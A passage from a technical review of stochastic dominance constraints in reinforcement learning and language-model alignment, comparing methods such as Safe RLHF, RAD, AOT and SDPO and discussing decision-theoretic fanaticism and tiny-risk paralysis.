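The concavity assumption suits portfolios, whose payoffs are linear in the shares and whose scenarios do not depend on the investor's choice. But an agent's policy changes the probabilities of different runs, so the problem is generally not convex. Suppose an agent takes an action with probability q at each of two steps and earns 1 only if it takes the action both times. Its expected reward is q², which has a slope of zero at q = 0. A gradient method that starts at q = 0 therefore never moves, although q = 1 gives an expected reward of 1.

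*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) also describes policy optimization as non-convex, but notes that researchers have proved global convergence in the tabular case, where the policy has separate parameters for each state and action. Those results concern expected reward. They do not automatically apply to the dominance algorithm, because its implied utility function changes as the worst threshold changes. If the algorithm stops in a reinforcement learning problem, a dominating policy may still exist.

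### Results for cliffs, images and portfolios

Cen and colleagues tested policy learning on another grid with a cliff. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling, and it sometimes moved in a random direction. They adjusted the probability of a random move and the discount factor so that a short route near the cliff and a safer detour had similar expected returns.

The dominance algorithm's policy had a mean return of 0.484, compared with 0.479 for REINFORCE, a standard method that maximizes the mean. It also had a consistently lower expected shortfall and a smaller probability of falling. The test was favorable for dominance because the means were similar. If the risky route had a clearly higher mean, the safe route would not dominate it, and an algorithm that started with the risky route could keep it.

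In image classification, the random outcome is the loss on an image, which is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. The table compares the dominance algorithm with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), using results from 30 random seeds.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Average loss | Average deviation from the median loss |
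|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dominance | 99.16% | 0.0283 | 0.0286 |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.17% | 0.0289 | 0.0293 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dominance | 91.2% | 0.293 | 0.292 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.4% | 0.339 | 0.337 |

The dominance algorithm reduced the average loss on CIFAR-10 by about 14 percent, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Cen and colleagues also report a lower worst-case loss when the distribution of images shifts, 0.322 compared with 0.373. They calculated both figures by adding a tenth of the average deviation to the average loss, rather than by testing on shifted images. The deviation adds little information here because it almost equals the average loss, as happens when most losses are close to zero.

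The portfolio test used simulated returns on 100 stocks with frequent extreme values. Maximizing only the mean gave a mean return of 0.501, a variance of 7.496 and a Sharpe ratio (here the mean divided by the standard deviation) of about 0.18. Subtracting half the variance from the mean in the objective gave a mean return of 0.207, a variance of 0.134 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.57. No method had both the highest mean and the lowest variance. Cen and colleagues judge the dominance portfolio a reasonable compromise and point out that their method does not require the user to choose a weight for the variance. But the user still has to choose the range of thresholds, the margin and the starting portfolio.

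### How much an undominated policy guarantees

An undominated policy avoids some clear mistakes, such as taking more risk for the same mean. However, many policies may be undominated, as in the running example, where every share is. A policy with a uniquely highest mean is always undominated, because any policy that dominated it would need at least as high a mean.

As with Wilkinson's lotteries, an undominated policy can therefore stake everything on a tiny chance. For example, a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of paying two billion has a mean of 2, compared with a sure payment of 1. At a threshold η between 1 and two billion, the gamble's expected shortfall minus the sure payment's is 1 − η/10⁹. The sure payment therefore dominates on any range of positive thresholds that ends below one billion, but not on a range that extends further. An upper limit on the thresholds can exclude the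 gamble, but only by ignoring the part of the prize above that limit.

Some undominated policies are not optimal for any expected-utility maximizer. Suppose A pays a sure 1, B pays 0 or 3 with equal probability, and P pays 0, 1 or 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Neither A nor B dominates P, because A has a lower mean and B is more likely to pay 0. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B gives 0, 1 or 3 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which first-order dominates P. Anyone who prefers more to less therefore expects more utility from A or from B than from P. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* also finds that an undominated set can include policies that no expected-utility maximizer would choose.

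The starting policy strongly influences which undominated policy the algorithm of Cen and colleagues finds. Apart from sampling error, each new policy dominates the previous one on the chosen range of thresholds, so the final policy dominates the starting policy there. The starting policy is therefore a benchmark, and dominating a reckless one provides little protection. Unlike an optimizer with a dominance constraint, neither this algorithm nor ORDO, the algorithm for several rewards by Kaya and colleagues, maximizes the mean among the policies that dominate the starting one.

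## Training a policy to dominate a reference policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy already in use is an obvious benchmark for a dominance constraint. Its outcome distribution is achievable, because the agent can always keep the old policy. Developers can also run it as many times as is practical, whereas an investor has only one history of returns. Cen and colleagues' algorithm, described above, replaces its benchmark whenever it accepts a new policy. The methods below instead use a fixed policy or a fixed set of data as the benchmark.

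### Methods that compare averages

Safe policy improvement uses an existing policy as a baseline. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) defines it for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return must be at most a small slack ζ below the baseline's. This probability accounts for the risk that the dataset is misleading, not for the spread of returns. A risky policy with a higher mean can therefore meet the requirement without dominating the baseline.

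Most work on language models starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a model on example answers. The result usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to score answers so that the probability of preferring the first is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88 percent.
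3. Reinforcement learning changes the language model π to maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref), where x is a prompt and y an answer. The KL term measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference's.

The reward model scores each complete answer once. Because rewards do not accumulate over steps, the difficulties with Bellman recursion do not arise.

A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, although a refusal can be harmless and useless. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to judge the two separately and trained a cost model alongside the reward model. Harmful answers should get positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. Their goal was a cost of at most zero for every answer, but they found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

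E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

If the limit on average cost is zero, a model can meet it by giving nine answers that each have a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 15, since the average is −0.3. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Safe RLHF as risk-neutral for this kind of reason.

Other methods still constrain an average but change the requirement it must meet. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the average cost is below the limit. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires the model's average safety score to exceed the reference's by a set margin. Limiting the average can also improve other parts of the cost distribution. *BeaverTails* (2023), which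 introduced a dataset of human safety judgments, reports that Safe RLHF shifted a 7-billion-parameter model's cost distribution toward lower costs.

### How RAD measures improvement

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, set out to replace the limit on average cost with first-order dominance over the reference policy. They call their method Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Lower costs are better here, so the learned policy dominates if its cost quantile Q_θ(q) is no higher than the reference's Q_ref(q) at every level q. RAD adds up the gaps at the levels where the learned policy is better:

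Gain = ∫₀¹ (Q_ref(q) − Q_θ(q))₊ dq.

It then maximizes the usual RLHF objective subject to Gain ≥ κ, where κ is a chosen margin.

To estimate the gain, the algorithm samples answers from both policies, scores them with the cost model and takes N quantiles of each set of costs. It then treats the gain as an optimal transport problem, in which each learned cost x is paired with a reference cost y and the gain is the smallest possible average of (y − x)₊ over the pairs. Suppose the learned costs are 1 and 8 and the reference costs are 4 and 10. Pairing them in order gives 3 and 2, which average 2.5, while pairing 1 with 10 and 8 with 4 gives 9 and 0, which average 4.5. Pairing in order is always optimal, so the algorithm can compute the gain by sorting both sets of costs.

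The best matching can change abruptly when the costs change slightly, which makes gradients unreliable. RAD therefore adds an entropy term that spreads each cost's weight over several matches. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this smoothed problem. It starts from a table with entries exp(−(yⱼ − xᵢ)₊/χ), where χ sets the amount of smoothing, and alternately rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1/N. RAD uses χ = 0.01.

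### The policy gradient and the quantile weights

RAD trains the model with REINFORCE, which makes sampled answers more likely in proportion to a score. The score of an answer is

r̃(x, y) + λ Σᵢ gᵢ 1[c(x, y) ≤ qᵢ].

Here r̃ is the reward minus the KL penalty, qᵢ is the learned policy's i-th cost quantile, and gᵢ is the rate at which the gain rises as qᵢ falls. The indicator 1[·] equals 1 if the answer's cost is at or below qᵢ and 0 otherwise. The multiplier λ rises when the gain is below κ and falls when the gain is above κ.

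Without smoothing, gᵢ is 1/N at levels where the learned policy is better than the reference and zero where it is worse. If the policy is better at every level, an answer's bonus is therefore λ times the share of quantiles at or above its cost. The bonus depends on how the cost ranks among the policy's own answers, not on its size, so answers with costs of 30 and 1,000 both get a bonus of zero if both costs are above every quantile.

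This happens because RAD simplifies the gradient of a quantile. The exact formula divides by the probability density of costs at that quantile, but RAD omits the density because it is unknown. For normally distributed costs, this understates the influence of the 95th percentile relative to the median by a factor of about four. If RAD included the density and the policy were better at every quantile, the bonus would be −λc plus a constant, the same penalty as in Safe RLHF.

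RAD can also multiply the gap at each level by a weight w(q), with the weights averaging one. Weights that rise with q emphasize the highest costs and correspond to the spectral risk measures described earlier. Chittepu and colleagues tested seven choices:

- **Uniform:** equal weight at every level.
- **CVaR:** a weight of 10 on the worst tenth of costs and zero elsewhere.
- **Linear and power:** weights of 2q and 3q².
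- **Exponential:** weights that are 20 times as large at the top as at the bottom.
- **Wang:** a weighting from insurance pricing.
- **VaR:** weight concentrated around the 90th percentile.

### Whether the constraint delivers dominance

RAD's constraint sets a minimum for the total improvement across levels, but it does not limit deterioration at any of them. Suppose the reference policy's four equally likely costs are all 10, and the learned policy's are 0, 0, 0 and 30. The gain is (10 + 10 + 10)/4 = 7.5, so the learned policy satisfies the constraint for any κ up to 7.5, although the worst cost has tripled. If the worst cost were 1,000 instead of 30, the gain would still be 7.5, but the average cost would rise from 10 to 250.

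The missing quantity is the total gap at the levels where the learned policy is worse:

Deterioration = ∫₀¹ (Q_θ(q) − Q_ref(q))₊ dq.

It equals 5 in the example with a worst cost of 30. Dominance holds exactly when it is zero, and it is also the transport distance to the nearest dominating distribution. The two gaps are related by

Gain − Deterioration = E[C_ref] − E[C_θ],

where C_ref and C_θ are the random costs of the two policies.

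The gain is therefore never smaller than the reduction in average cost. Any policy that lowers the average cost by κ satisfies RAD's unweighted constraint, but some policies satisfy it with a smaller reduction. With the same threshold, the constraint is therefore weaker than the limit on average cost that it was meant to improve on. In the example, the average falls by only 2.5, so Safe RLHF with a required reduction of 7.5 would reject the policy, but RAD with κ = 7.5 would accept it.

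Weighting the worst costs only partly solves the problem. If all the weight is on the worst quarter, the policy with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 30 has no gain and fails. But the same problem can occur within the tail. Suppose the reference policy always has a cost of 10, and the learned policy has a cost of 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. Nine of the ten worst cases improve by 10, so the CVaR-weighted gain is 9, even though the average cost in the worst tenth rises from 10 to 100.

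Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen spectral risk falls by at least κ minus the weighted deterioration. They acknowledge that the full reduction of κ is guaranteed only if this deterioration, or "reverse violations", vanishes, which they say typically happens near convergence.

The training rule gives some reason to expect this. In the four-cost example, an answer with a cost of 0 gets a bonus of 0.75λ and one with a cost of 30 gets none, so training tends to make the higher-cost answer less likely. But this effect weakens as λ falls, and λ falls whenever the gain exceeds κ. Chittepu and colleagues do not report the deterioration separately, so their claim about convergence remains untested.

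A direct limit on deterioration would fix this problem. Another approach is the method in *Beyond Expectations: Quantile-Guided Alignment for Risk-Calibrated Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025), which lets users specify the improvement they want at any quantile. A requirement at the highest quantile would rule out the policy with a cost of 30.

Even exact dominance would not guarantee a better answer to every prompt, because the cost distribution pools all prompts. As with any sampled constraint, harmful answers too rare to appear in the samples do not affect the estimated quantiles.

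### RAD compared with Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on the Alpaca instruction dataset to obtain the reference policy, and trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails. They set κ to 10 and, because the reference policy's average cost was close to zero, gave Safe RLHF a matching limit of −10. They trained each version with three random seeds.

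The table compares the RAD variants with Safe RLHF and gives standard deviations across seeds. Positive differences favor RAD. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

| Weights | Safe answers | Difference in average cost | Difference in weighted risk | HarmBench wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
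| Uniform | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 7.92 ± 11.23 | 7.92 ± 11.23 | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| VaR | 0.88 ± 0.10 | −66.06 ± 46.66 | −2.95 ± 10.93 | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| CVaR | 0.97 ± 0.00 | −12.54 ± 2.80 | 56.61 ± 10.39 | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| Linear | 0.94 ± 0.03 | −7.33 ± 7.63 | −0.49 ± 11.59 | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| Wang | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 5.74 ± 5.00 | 27.91 ± 14.99 | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |
| Power | 0.96 ± 0.01 | −3.50 ± 6.34 | 9.45 ± 8.67 | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
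| Exponential | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 8.18 ± 11.04 | 22.16 ± 10.04 | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the reference policy. Five of the seven RAD variants did better than Safe RLHF, and CVaR reduced the share of unsafe answers from Safe RLHF's 7 percent to 3 percent. But safety was measured with the same cost model used to train the policies, so some of the improvement may come from policies learning to exploit that model's errors.

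The two difference columns show what Chittepu and colleagues call dominance differences, the gain minus the deterioration. These measure differences in average cost or weighted risk and do not test dominance. Their scale is arbitrary, so it is safest to compare sizes only within the average-cost column. With three seeds, only the two CVaR differences are significantly different from zero in a t-test at the 5 percent level. CVaR lowered the risk in the worst tenth of answers but had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so its cost distribution cannot dominate Safe RLHF's, because a dominating distribution would have a lower average.

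The uniform variant is the closest to a controlled comparison, because it has the same target for average cost as Safe RLHF. It did about as well as Safe RLHF on safe answers, average cost and HarmBench. This suggests that the CVaR variant's improvement came from emphasizing the worst costs, not from replacing an average with a quantile gap. A plain CVaR constraint would test this explanation, but the experiment did not include one. The training methods also differed, since RAD used REINFORCE with two answers per prompt and Safe RLHF used an algorithm with a separate value network.

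Gains in safety sometimes came with a loss of helpfulness. The VaR, CVaR and linear variants won fewer helpfulness comparisons against Safe RLHF, based on reward-model scores. The other four variants were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

On HarmBench, five variants won more often than they lost against Safe RLHF, and the uniform and Wang variants lost slightly more often. The power variant had the clearest lead, with standard deviations of 2.0 points for its wins and 2.7 for its losses. All seven variants beat the reference policy in 67 to 77 percent of comparisons, but Safe RLHF also beat it in 68 percent. The VaR variant had the lowest share of safe answers according to the cost model but the highest win rate on HarmBench, so the cost model and the HarmBench judge evidently measure harmlessness differently.

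There is other evidence that GPT-4o-mini is an imperfect judge of harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used different prompts in a later study, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, and found a correlation of 0.73 between its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 0.13 for specialized reward and cost models. They concluded that GPT tends to merge the two into a single impression of quality. The study returned to constraining average cost and found that Safe RLHF had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods tested, which did not include RAD.

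### Preferred answers and rejected answers

RAD adapts its transport calculation from Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), the method in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024). AOT trains on existing answers that people have marked as preferred or rejected. It needs no separate reward model, because it defines an answer's reward as log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is positive if the trained model is more likely than the reference to give that answer.

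AOT has two versions, which make different comparisons:

- **Unpaired:** the rewards of preferred answers should dominate the rewards of rejected answers. Both distributions change during training, so the reference policy is not the benchmark, although it enters the definition of reward.
- **Paired:** for each prompt, the method computes the log of how many times more likely the model is to give the preferred answer than the rejected one. The distribution of this margin under the trained model should dominate its distribution under the reference policy.

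In both versions, the algorithm sorts the two sets of numbers, matches them in order as u₁, …, uₙ and v₁, …, vₙ, and minimizes

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−β(uᵢ − vᵢ))).

The penalty is large where uᵢ is well below vᵢ. AOT penalizes a policy where it fails to dominate the reference, whereas RAD requires a minimum amount of dominance. Melnyk and colleagues also consider a squared penalty that applies only where uᵢ is below vᵢ. In the four-cost example, the policy with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 30 would get a penalty of 20²/4 = 100, and a policy that lowered every cost to 5 would get none.

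Comparing distributions is a looser test than comparing the two answers to each prompt, as the standard method of direct preference optimization (DPO) does. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers have rewards of 1 and 2 on one prompt and 4 and 0 on another. The ordering is wrong on the first prompt, but the preferred rewards, 1 and 4, still dominate the rejected ones, 0 and 2. But unpaired AOT can use datasets that have only one rated answer per prompt.

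Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on more than 60,000 pairs of answers. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers. Unpaired AOT scored 31.3 percent and paired AOT 29.9 percent, compared with 27.4 percent for DPO and 17.1 percent for the original model. Results on six other benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics and common sense, were similar across methods. Larger batches improved AOT's AlpacaEval scores, as expected, because AOT estimates distributions from each batch.

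These tests measure general answer quality, not rare harm, and Melnyk and colleagues state that AOT alone is not enough for safe deployment. Dominance in their rewards means only that the model has shifted probability toward answers people preferred, so we can't infer from it how harmful the model's worst new answers will be.

### Improvement for users who disagree

People's preferences can conflict, so a method that optimizes for the average user can leave some users worse off. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) requires the new policy to dominate the initial policy separately for each user. Each user ranks a set of outputs, and the new policy's expected reward must be at least as high as the initial policy's under every reward function consistent with that ranking. This is first-order dominance with ranks in place of numerical outcomes.

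The method, SDPO, can safely move probability from one output to another if every user ranks the second at least as high. Suppose the initial policy chooses outputs A, B and C with equal probability, and there are two users, one who ranks them A, B, C and one who ranks them B, A, C. SDPO can move probability from C to A or B, but not between A and B. It goes through the users in random order, moving probability to each user's favorite output from outputs that everyone ranks lower. It then trains the policy toward the resulting distribution.

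Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on a simulated robot that moves across a plane to a goal. Two simulated users preferred short paths, and one of them also wanted to avoid certain regions. They compared SDPO with a policy trained on a weighted combination of the users' true rewards and with self-play preference optimization (SPO), which learns from pairwise comparisons. The table gives changes in reward from the initial policy, in standard deviations of that policy's reward. The last two columns give the percentage of sampled paths that could be paired one to one with paths from the initial policy so that the user preferred the new path in each pair. Full first-order dominance in the sample would give 100 percent.

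| Method | Reward, user 1 | Reward, user 2 | Equal mix of rewards | Pairs, user 1 | Pairs, user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | 0.843 | −0.404 | 0.549 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| SPO | 1.800 | −0.223 | 1.772 | 100.0% | 41.0% |
| SDPO | 0.620 | 0.438 | 1.090 | 100.0% | 98.8% |

Only SDPO improved the results for both users, and it came close to dominance for each. SPO achieved a larger improvement in the equal mix of rewards but made the second user's results worse. The test had only two users, who agreed that shorter paths were better. With more users or sharper disagreements, few changes may be acceptable to everyone. If two users rank all outputs in exactly opposite orders, no change to the initial policy can satisfy both constraints.

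## Whether dominance constraints prevent fanaticism without paralysis

A policy that dominates a safe reference cannot risk everything on a small chance of a large payoff. Suppose the benchmark always pays 1, and a gamble pays V with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Because the gamble can pay less than 1, it fails both first-order and second-order dominance over the benchmark, however large V is.

However, the constraint guarantees only the benchmark's payoff of 1. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure 2 and a lottery that pays 1 for certain, plus V with probability ε. Both options dominate the benchmark, so the agent picks the one with the higher mean. The lottery's mean is 1 + εV, which exceeds 2 when εV exceeds 1. If ε is one in a billion, the agent gives up half of its sure payoff for any prize above a billion. With 100 to spend and the same benchmark, it would stake 99, the most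 the constraint allows, on a long shot with a large enough prize.

Raising the benchmark to a guaranteed payoff of 2 would rule out this lottery, but it would also rule out an option that pays 1,000 with 99.9999 percent probability and 1.99 otherwise.

### A bounded objective

A bounded utility function limits how much the agent values large prizes. Suppose the agent maximizes the expected value of u(t) = t/(t + K), which equals one half at t = K and approaches 1 as t grows. Even an infinite prize would raise the lottery's expected utility only to u(1) + ε(1 − u(1)), which is less than u(2) whenever ε is below 1/(K + 2). With K = 98, the agent prefers the sure 2 to any such lottery in which the probability of winning the prize is below 1 percent.

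Someone has to choose K, and a large value brings fanaticism back. With K at a billion, the agent again accepts chances of about one in a billion if the prize is large enough. Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* makes the same point about very high bounds. Most of the protection against fanaticism here comes from the bounded objective, since an agent maximizing it without any dominance constraint would still choose a sure 1 over the original gamble whenever ε was below 1/(K + 1).

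*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) points out that bounded utilities can still give great weight to small changes in probability. Suppose an agent with K = 1 expects to receive 10,000 but has a one-in-a-million chance of receiving only 1. It can either remove this risk, which raises its mean by 0.01, or add 1 to its payoff in both cases. It removes the risk, because its utility at 10,000 is so close to the maximum that another 1 adds almost nothing. Some people would find this choice sensible. Tarsney's own example is an agent that prefers a tiny reduction in an already small risk of human extinction to saving a life. A dominance constraint with the status quo as its benchmark does not affect either choice, since every option improves on the status quo.

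Tarsney also proves that any rule that forbids all such trades has serious drawbacks. Suppose an agent always prefers a sure improvement of 1 to preventing a much larger loss in a single unlikely state. For illustration, suppose there are three equally likely states and a probability of one third counts as negligible.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
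| After step 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step adds 1 in every state and subtracts 4 from one. The agent prefers each row to the one above, yet it ends with a sure 3 instead of a sure 4. The same sequence works with a billion states and a loss of a billion and one. An agent that prefers more to less and has no cyclic preferences therefore cannot always prefer the sure improvement. It need not sometimes prefer the tiny shift in probability, however, because it may have no preference between the two. To rule that out, Tarsney needs the more contentious assumptions that preferences are complete and transitive.

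### A useful action that adds a tiny risk

Now suppose the benchmark returns 0, except for a one-in-a-billion chance of −1,000. A useful action returns 10 but raises the chance of −1,000 to 1.1 in a billion. The added risk lowers its mean by only 0.0000001, so its mean is still almost exactly 10 higher than the benchmark's.

Both orders forbid the action. It is more likely than the benchmark to produce an outcome at or below −1,000, which violates first-order dominance. At thresholds just above −1,000, its expected shortfall is higher by the same proportion, which violates second-order dominance. Replacing the gain of 10 with a gain of a billion changes neither comparison. Third-order dominance and every higher finite order also forbid the action, because only the worst outcome falls below thresholds just above −1,000.

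Almost everything an agent does slightly changes the probability of some catastrophe. An agent under an exact dominance constraint could therefore take only actions that lower the risk of the worst outcomes or leave it exactly unchanged. In practice, this would paralyze the agent, even if doing nothing is always allowed.

### Repairs that tolerate small violations

One fix is to allow a small slack in the expected shortfall, as before. The action's largest violation is 10⁻¹⁰ × 1,000 = 10⁻⁷, so a slack of that size permits it. Someone has to choose the slack, but once set, it is a fixed limit on harm that no gain, however large, can justify exceeding.

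Another repair is to compare only thresholds above some level a. For second-order dominance, the violation disappears just above 0, so a = 0.001 is high enough. For first-order dominance, the comparison has to start at 0, where it restricts nothing because the benchmark never yields more than 0. Even an action with a 50 percent chance of disaster would satisfy the constraint.

A third approach, almost stochastic dominance, excludes extreme utility functions from the set that must agree on a ranking. Hu and Stepanyan (2018), in *Reference-Based Almost Stochastic Dominance Rules with Application in Risk-Averse Optimization*, show why this is needed with a lottery ticket that pays $2 with 99 percent probability and nothing otherwise. No order of dominance ranks this ticket above a sure penny, because the utility function (x/2)^(1/1000) satisfies the conditions for every order. Under this function,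 a penny has more than 99 percent of the utility of $2, so it has higher expected utility than the ticket.

Leshno and Levy proposed the first such relaxation in 2002. Their first-order version allows violations to make up at most a small share of the area between the two distribution functions. The useful action has a violating area of 10⁻⁷ out of a total of about 10, a share of 10⁻⁸. Allowing this share means ignoring anyone who values a unit at one level of wealth about 100 million times as much as a unit at another.

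However, this relaxation permits fanaticism again. When a long shot replaces a sure 1, the violating area is 1 − ε and the favorable area is ε(V − 1), so the violating share shrinks toward zero as V grows. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁷ almost dominates a sure 1.

In 2012, Lizyayev and Ruszczyński proposed a version that is easier to compute. It requires X plus some nonnegative random amount with a small mean to dominate the benchmark. For second-order dominance, this is equivalent to the shortfall slack above, so a larger prize does not allow a larger violation.

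The table shows what else each repair permits if its setting is just loose enough, or nearly so, to permit the useful action.

| Repair | Setting | Also permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Slack in expected shortfall | 10⁻⁷ | an added 10⁻¹⁶ chance of losing a billion |
| Second-order thresholds from a upward | a = 0.001 | a gain of 10 with a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a million |
| First-order thresholds from a upward | a = 0 | any disaster with any probability |
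| Leshno and Levy's area rule | 10⁻⁸ | a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁷ in place of a sure 1 |

Hu and Stepanyan instead start from a reference function that approximates the decision maker's utility function. X must have at least as high an expected utility as the benchmark under every suitable utility function within a distance ε of the reference. Here ε now measures distance rather than probability. At ε = 1 the rule is ordinary dominance. With √(x/2) as the reference, the ticket beats the penny for every ε up to 0.398.

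To set ε, they ask which tickets the person would buy for $1. In their example, the tickets get progressively worse, and the buyer readily accepts the first three but hesitates at the fourth. The third ticket beats keeping the dollar up to a distance of 0.045, so the buyer's ε is 0.045.

The choice of reference function also determines whether the rule permits long shots. The definition caps each utility function at a fixed multiple of the reference. If the reference is √(x/V) on a range that extends to the prize V, the utility of a sure 1 approaches zero under every such function as V grows. The rule then ranks a chance at a large enough prize above the sure 1, however small that chance is. A reference that levels off, such as t/(t + K), prevents this for small probabilities, so the protection again comes from a bounded utility.

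### Adding background noise

Tarsney's 2019 paper on stochastic dominance as a general decision theory suggests a different fix. An option's total payoff is its own payoff plus a background payoff that the choice does not affect. If the background payoff is uncertain, adding it to both options' payoffs can make one option stochastically dominate the other, even when neither does without it.

Suppose the background has a Cauchy distribution with scale 100, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails and has half of its probability within 100 of the center. The background alone is below −1,000 about 3 percent of the time. A gain of 10 lowers the chance of a total below −1,000 by about 0.0003, far more than the 10⁻¹⁰ chance of disaster adds. The same is true at every other threshold, so the useful action now first-order dominates the benchmark. This would hold until the added chance of disaster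 reached about 1 in 1,900. Maximizing the mean would allow an added chance of up to about 1 in 100.

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 100, the action still violates the dominance constraint. The noise falls below −1,000 with a probability of only about 10⁻²³, so a gain of 10 prevents too few totals below that level to offset the added risk. Widening the Gaussian moves the violation further into the tail but never removes it. Tarsney's results therefore focus on noise whose tails are exponential or heavier.

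The comparison between the long shot and a sure 1 is different. Among the cases in which the background alone would fall below a given threshold, a sure 1 lifts some above it, while a vast prize V lifts a share ε. The long shot dominates only if, at every threshold, ε is at least as large as the share that the sure 1 lifts. For Cauchy noise of scale 100, the largest such share is about 0.007, so the constraint blocks the long shot for any smaller ε, however large V is.

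More generally, a chance ε of an enormous prize can replace a small sure amount only if that amount is at most about 138ε. The noise therefore acts much like a cap of 138 on the value of any prize.

Noise also makes a demanding benchmark practical. If the benchmark is the sure 2 from the earlier example, the constraint with noise rejects "1 plus V with probability ε" when ε is below about 0.007. Unlike the exact constraint, it still permits actions with a slightly higher risk of disaster. But the designer has to find a suitable benchmark for each choice and set the scale of the noise. As the scale grows, the constraint permits more long shots, and the comparison approaches a ranking by mean outcome.

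Cauchy noise does not work with second-order dominance, because its tails are so heavy that every expected shortfall is infinite. Laplace noise, whose tails are exactly exponential, avoids this problem. With a scale of 100, it permits the useful action under either order of dominance. When the alternative is a sure payoff of 1, it also blocks long shots whose chance of paying off is below about 1 percent.

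Tarsney treats the background noise as the agent's actual uncertainty about how much value the rest of the universe contains, not as a design choice. This uncertainty matters to anyone who cares at least partly about total value. An option is permissible if no available option dominates it once this uncertainty is included. The rule uses no separate objective or fixed benchmark.

One of the paper's theorems uses the same areas as Leshno and Levy's rule. An option dominates another if the ratio of its favorable area to its violating area exceeds the largest ratio between the noise densities at any two points no further apart than the range of payoffs. The useful action passes this test because its area ratio is about 10⁸, while the density ratio under the Cauchy noise above is about 104. For a long shot, the area ratio grows in proportion to V, but the density ratio eventually grows in proportion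 to V². So a larger prize does not automatically pass this test, whereas it does pass Leshno and Levy's.

Tarsney illustrates the difference with a gamble with a 50 percent chance of losing 1 and a probability p of a gain. The noise follows a Laplace distribution with 95 percent of its probability between −500 and 500.

| Gain | p at which the mean becomes positive | p at which the gamble dominates doing nothing |
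|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.252 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.003 |

Dominance follows expected value closely for the ordinary gamble but requires about twelve times the break-even probability for the long shot.

Someone who cares about the whole universe actually faces far more uncertainty. Tarsney argues that the scale of this uncertainty is at least a billion lives, partly because nobody knows how large the universe could be. This puts the threshold for giving up one sure life at roughly one in a billion. The theory lets people decline a 10⁻³⁰ chance of enabling 10⁵² future lives, but it can require them to accept chances that most would still call tiny. Tarsney accepts this result because the case for dominance seems much stronger than intuitions about such gambles.

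Below the threshold, the theory ranks the long shot neither above nor below the safe option. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, therefore calls this rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted". An artificial agent would need a further rule to choose between the two options, and if that rule maximized the mean, the agent would take the long shot.

### The price of refusing long shots

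One argument against refusing long shots uses a series of small trades. In an example that Kosonen's essay takes from Beckstead and Thomas, someone has one year to live, and the devil offers ten years with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. Each further offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of survival is below one in 10²¹.

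To avoid this outcome, an agent must refuse one of the trades or have intransitive preferences. A dominance constraint with one sure year as the benchmark rules out the first trade. An agent with the bounded utility t/(t + 100) accepts five trades and stops at a 99.5 percent chance of 100,000 years, which seems more reasonable. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, an earlier version of the 2022 paper, concedes that refusing a trade at some point may be a minor drawback.

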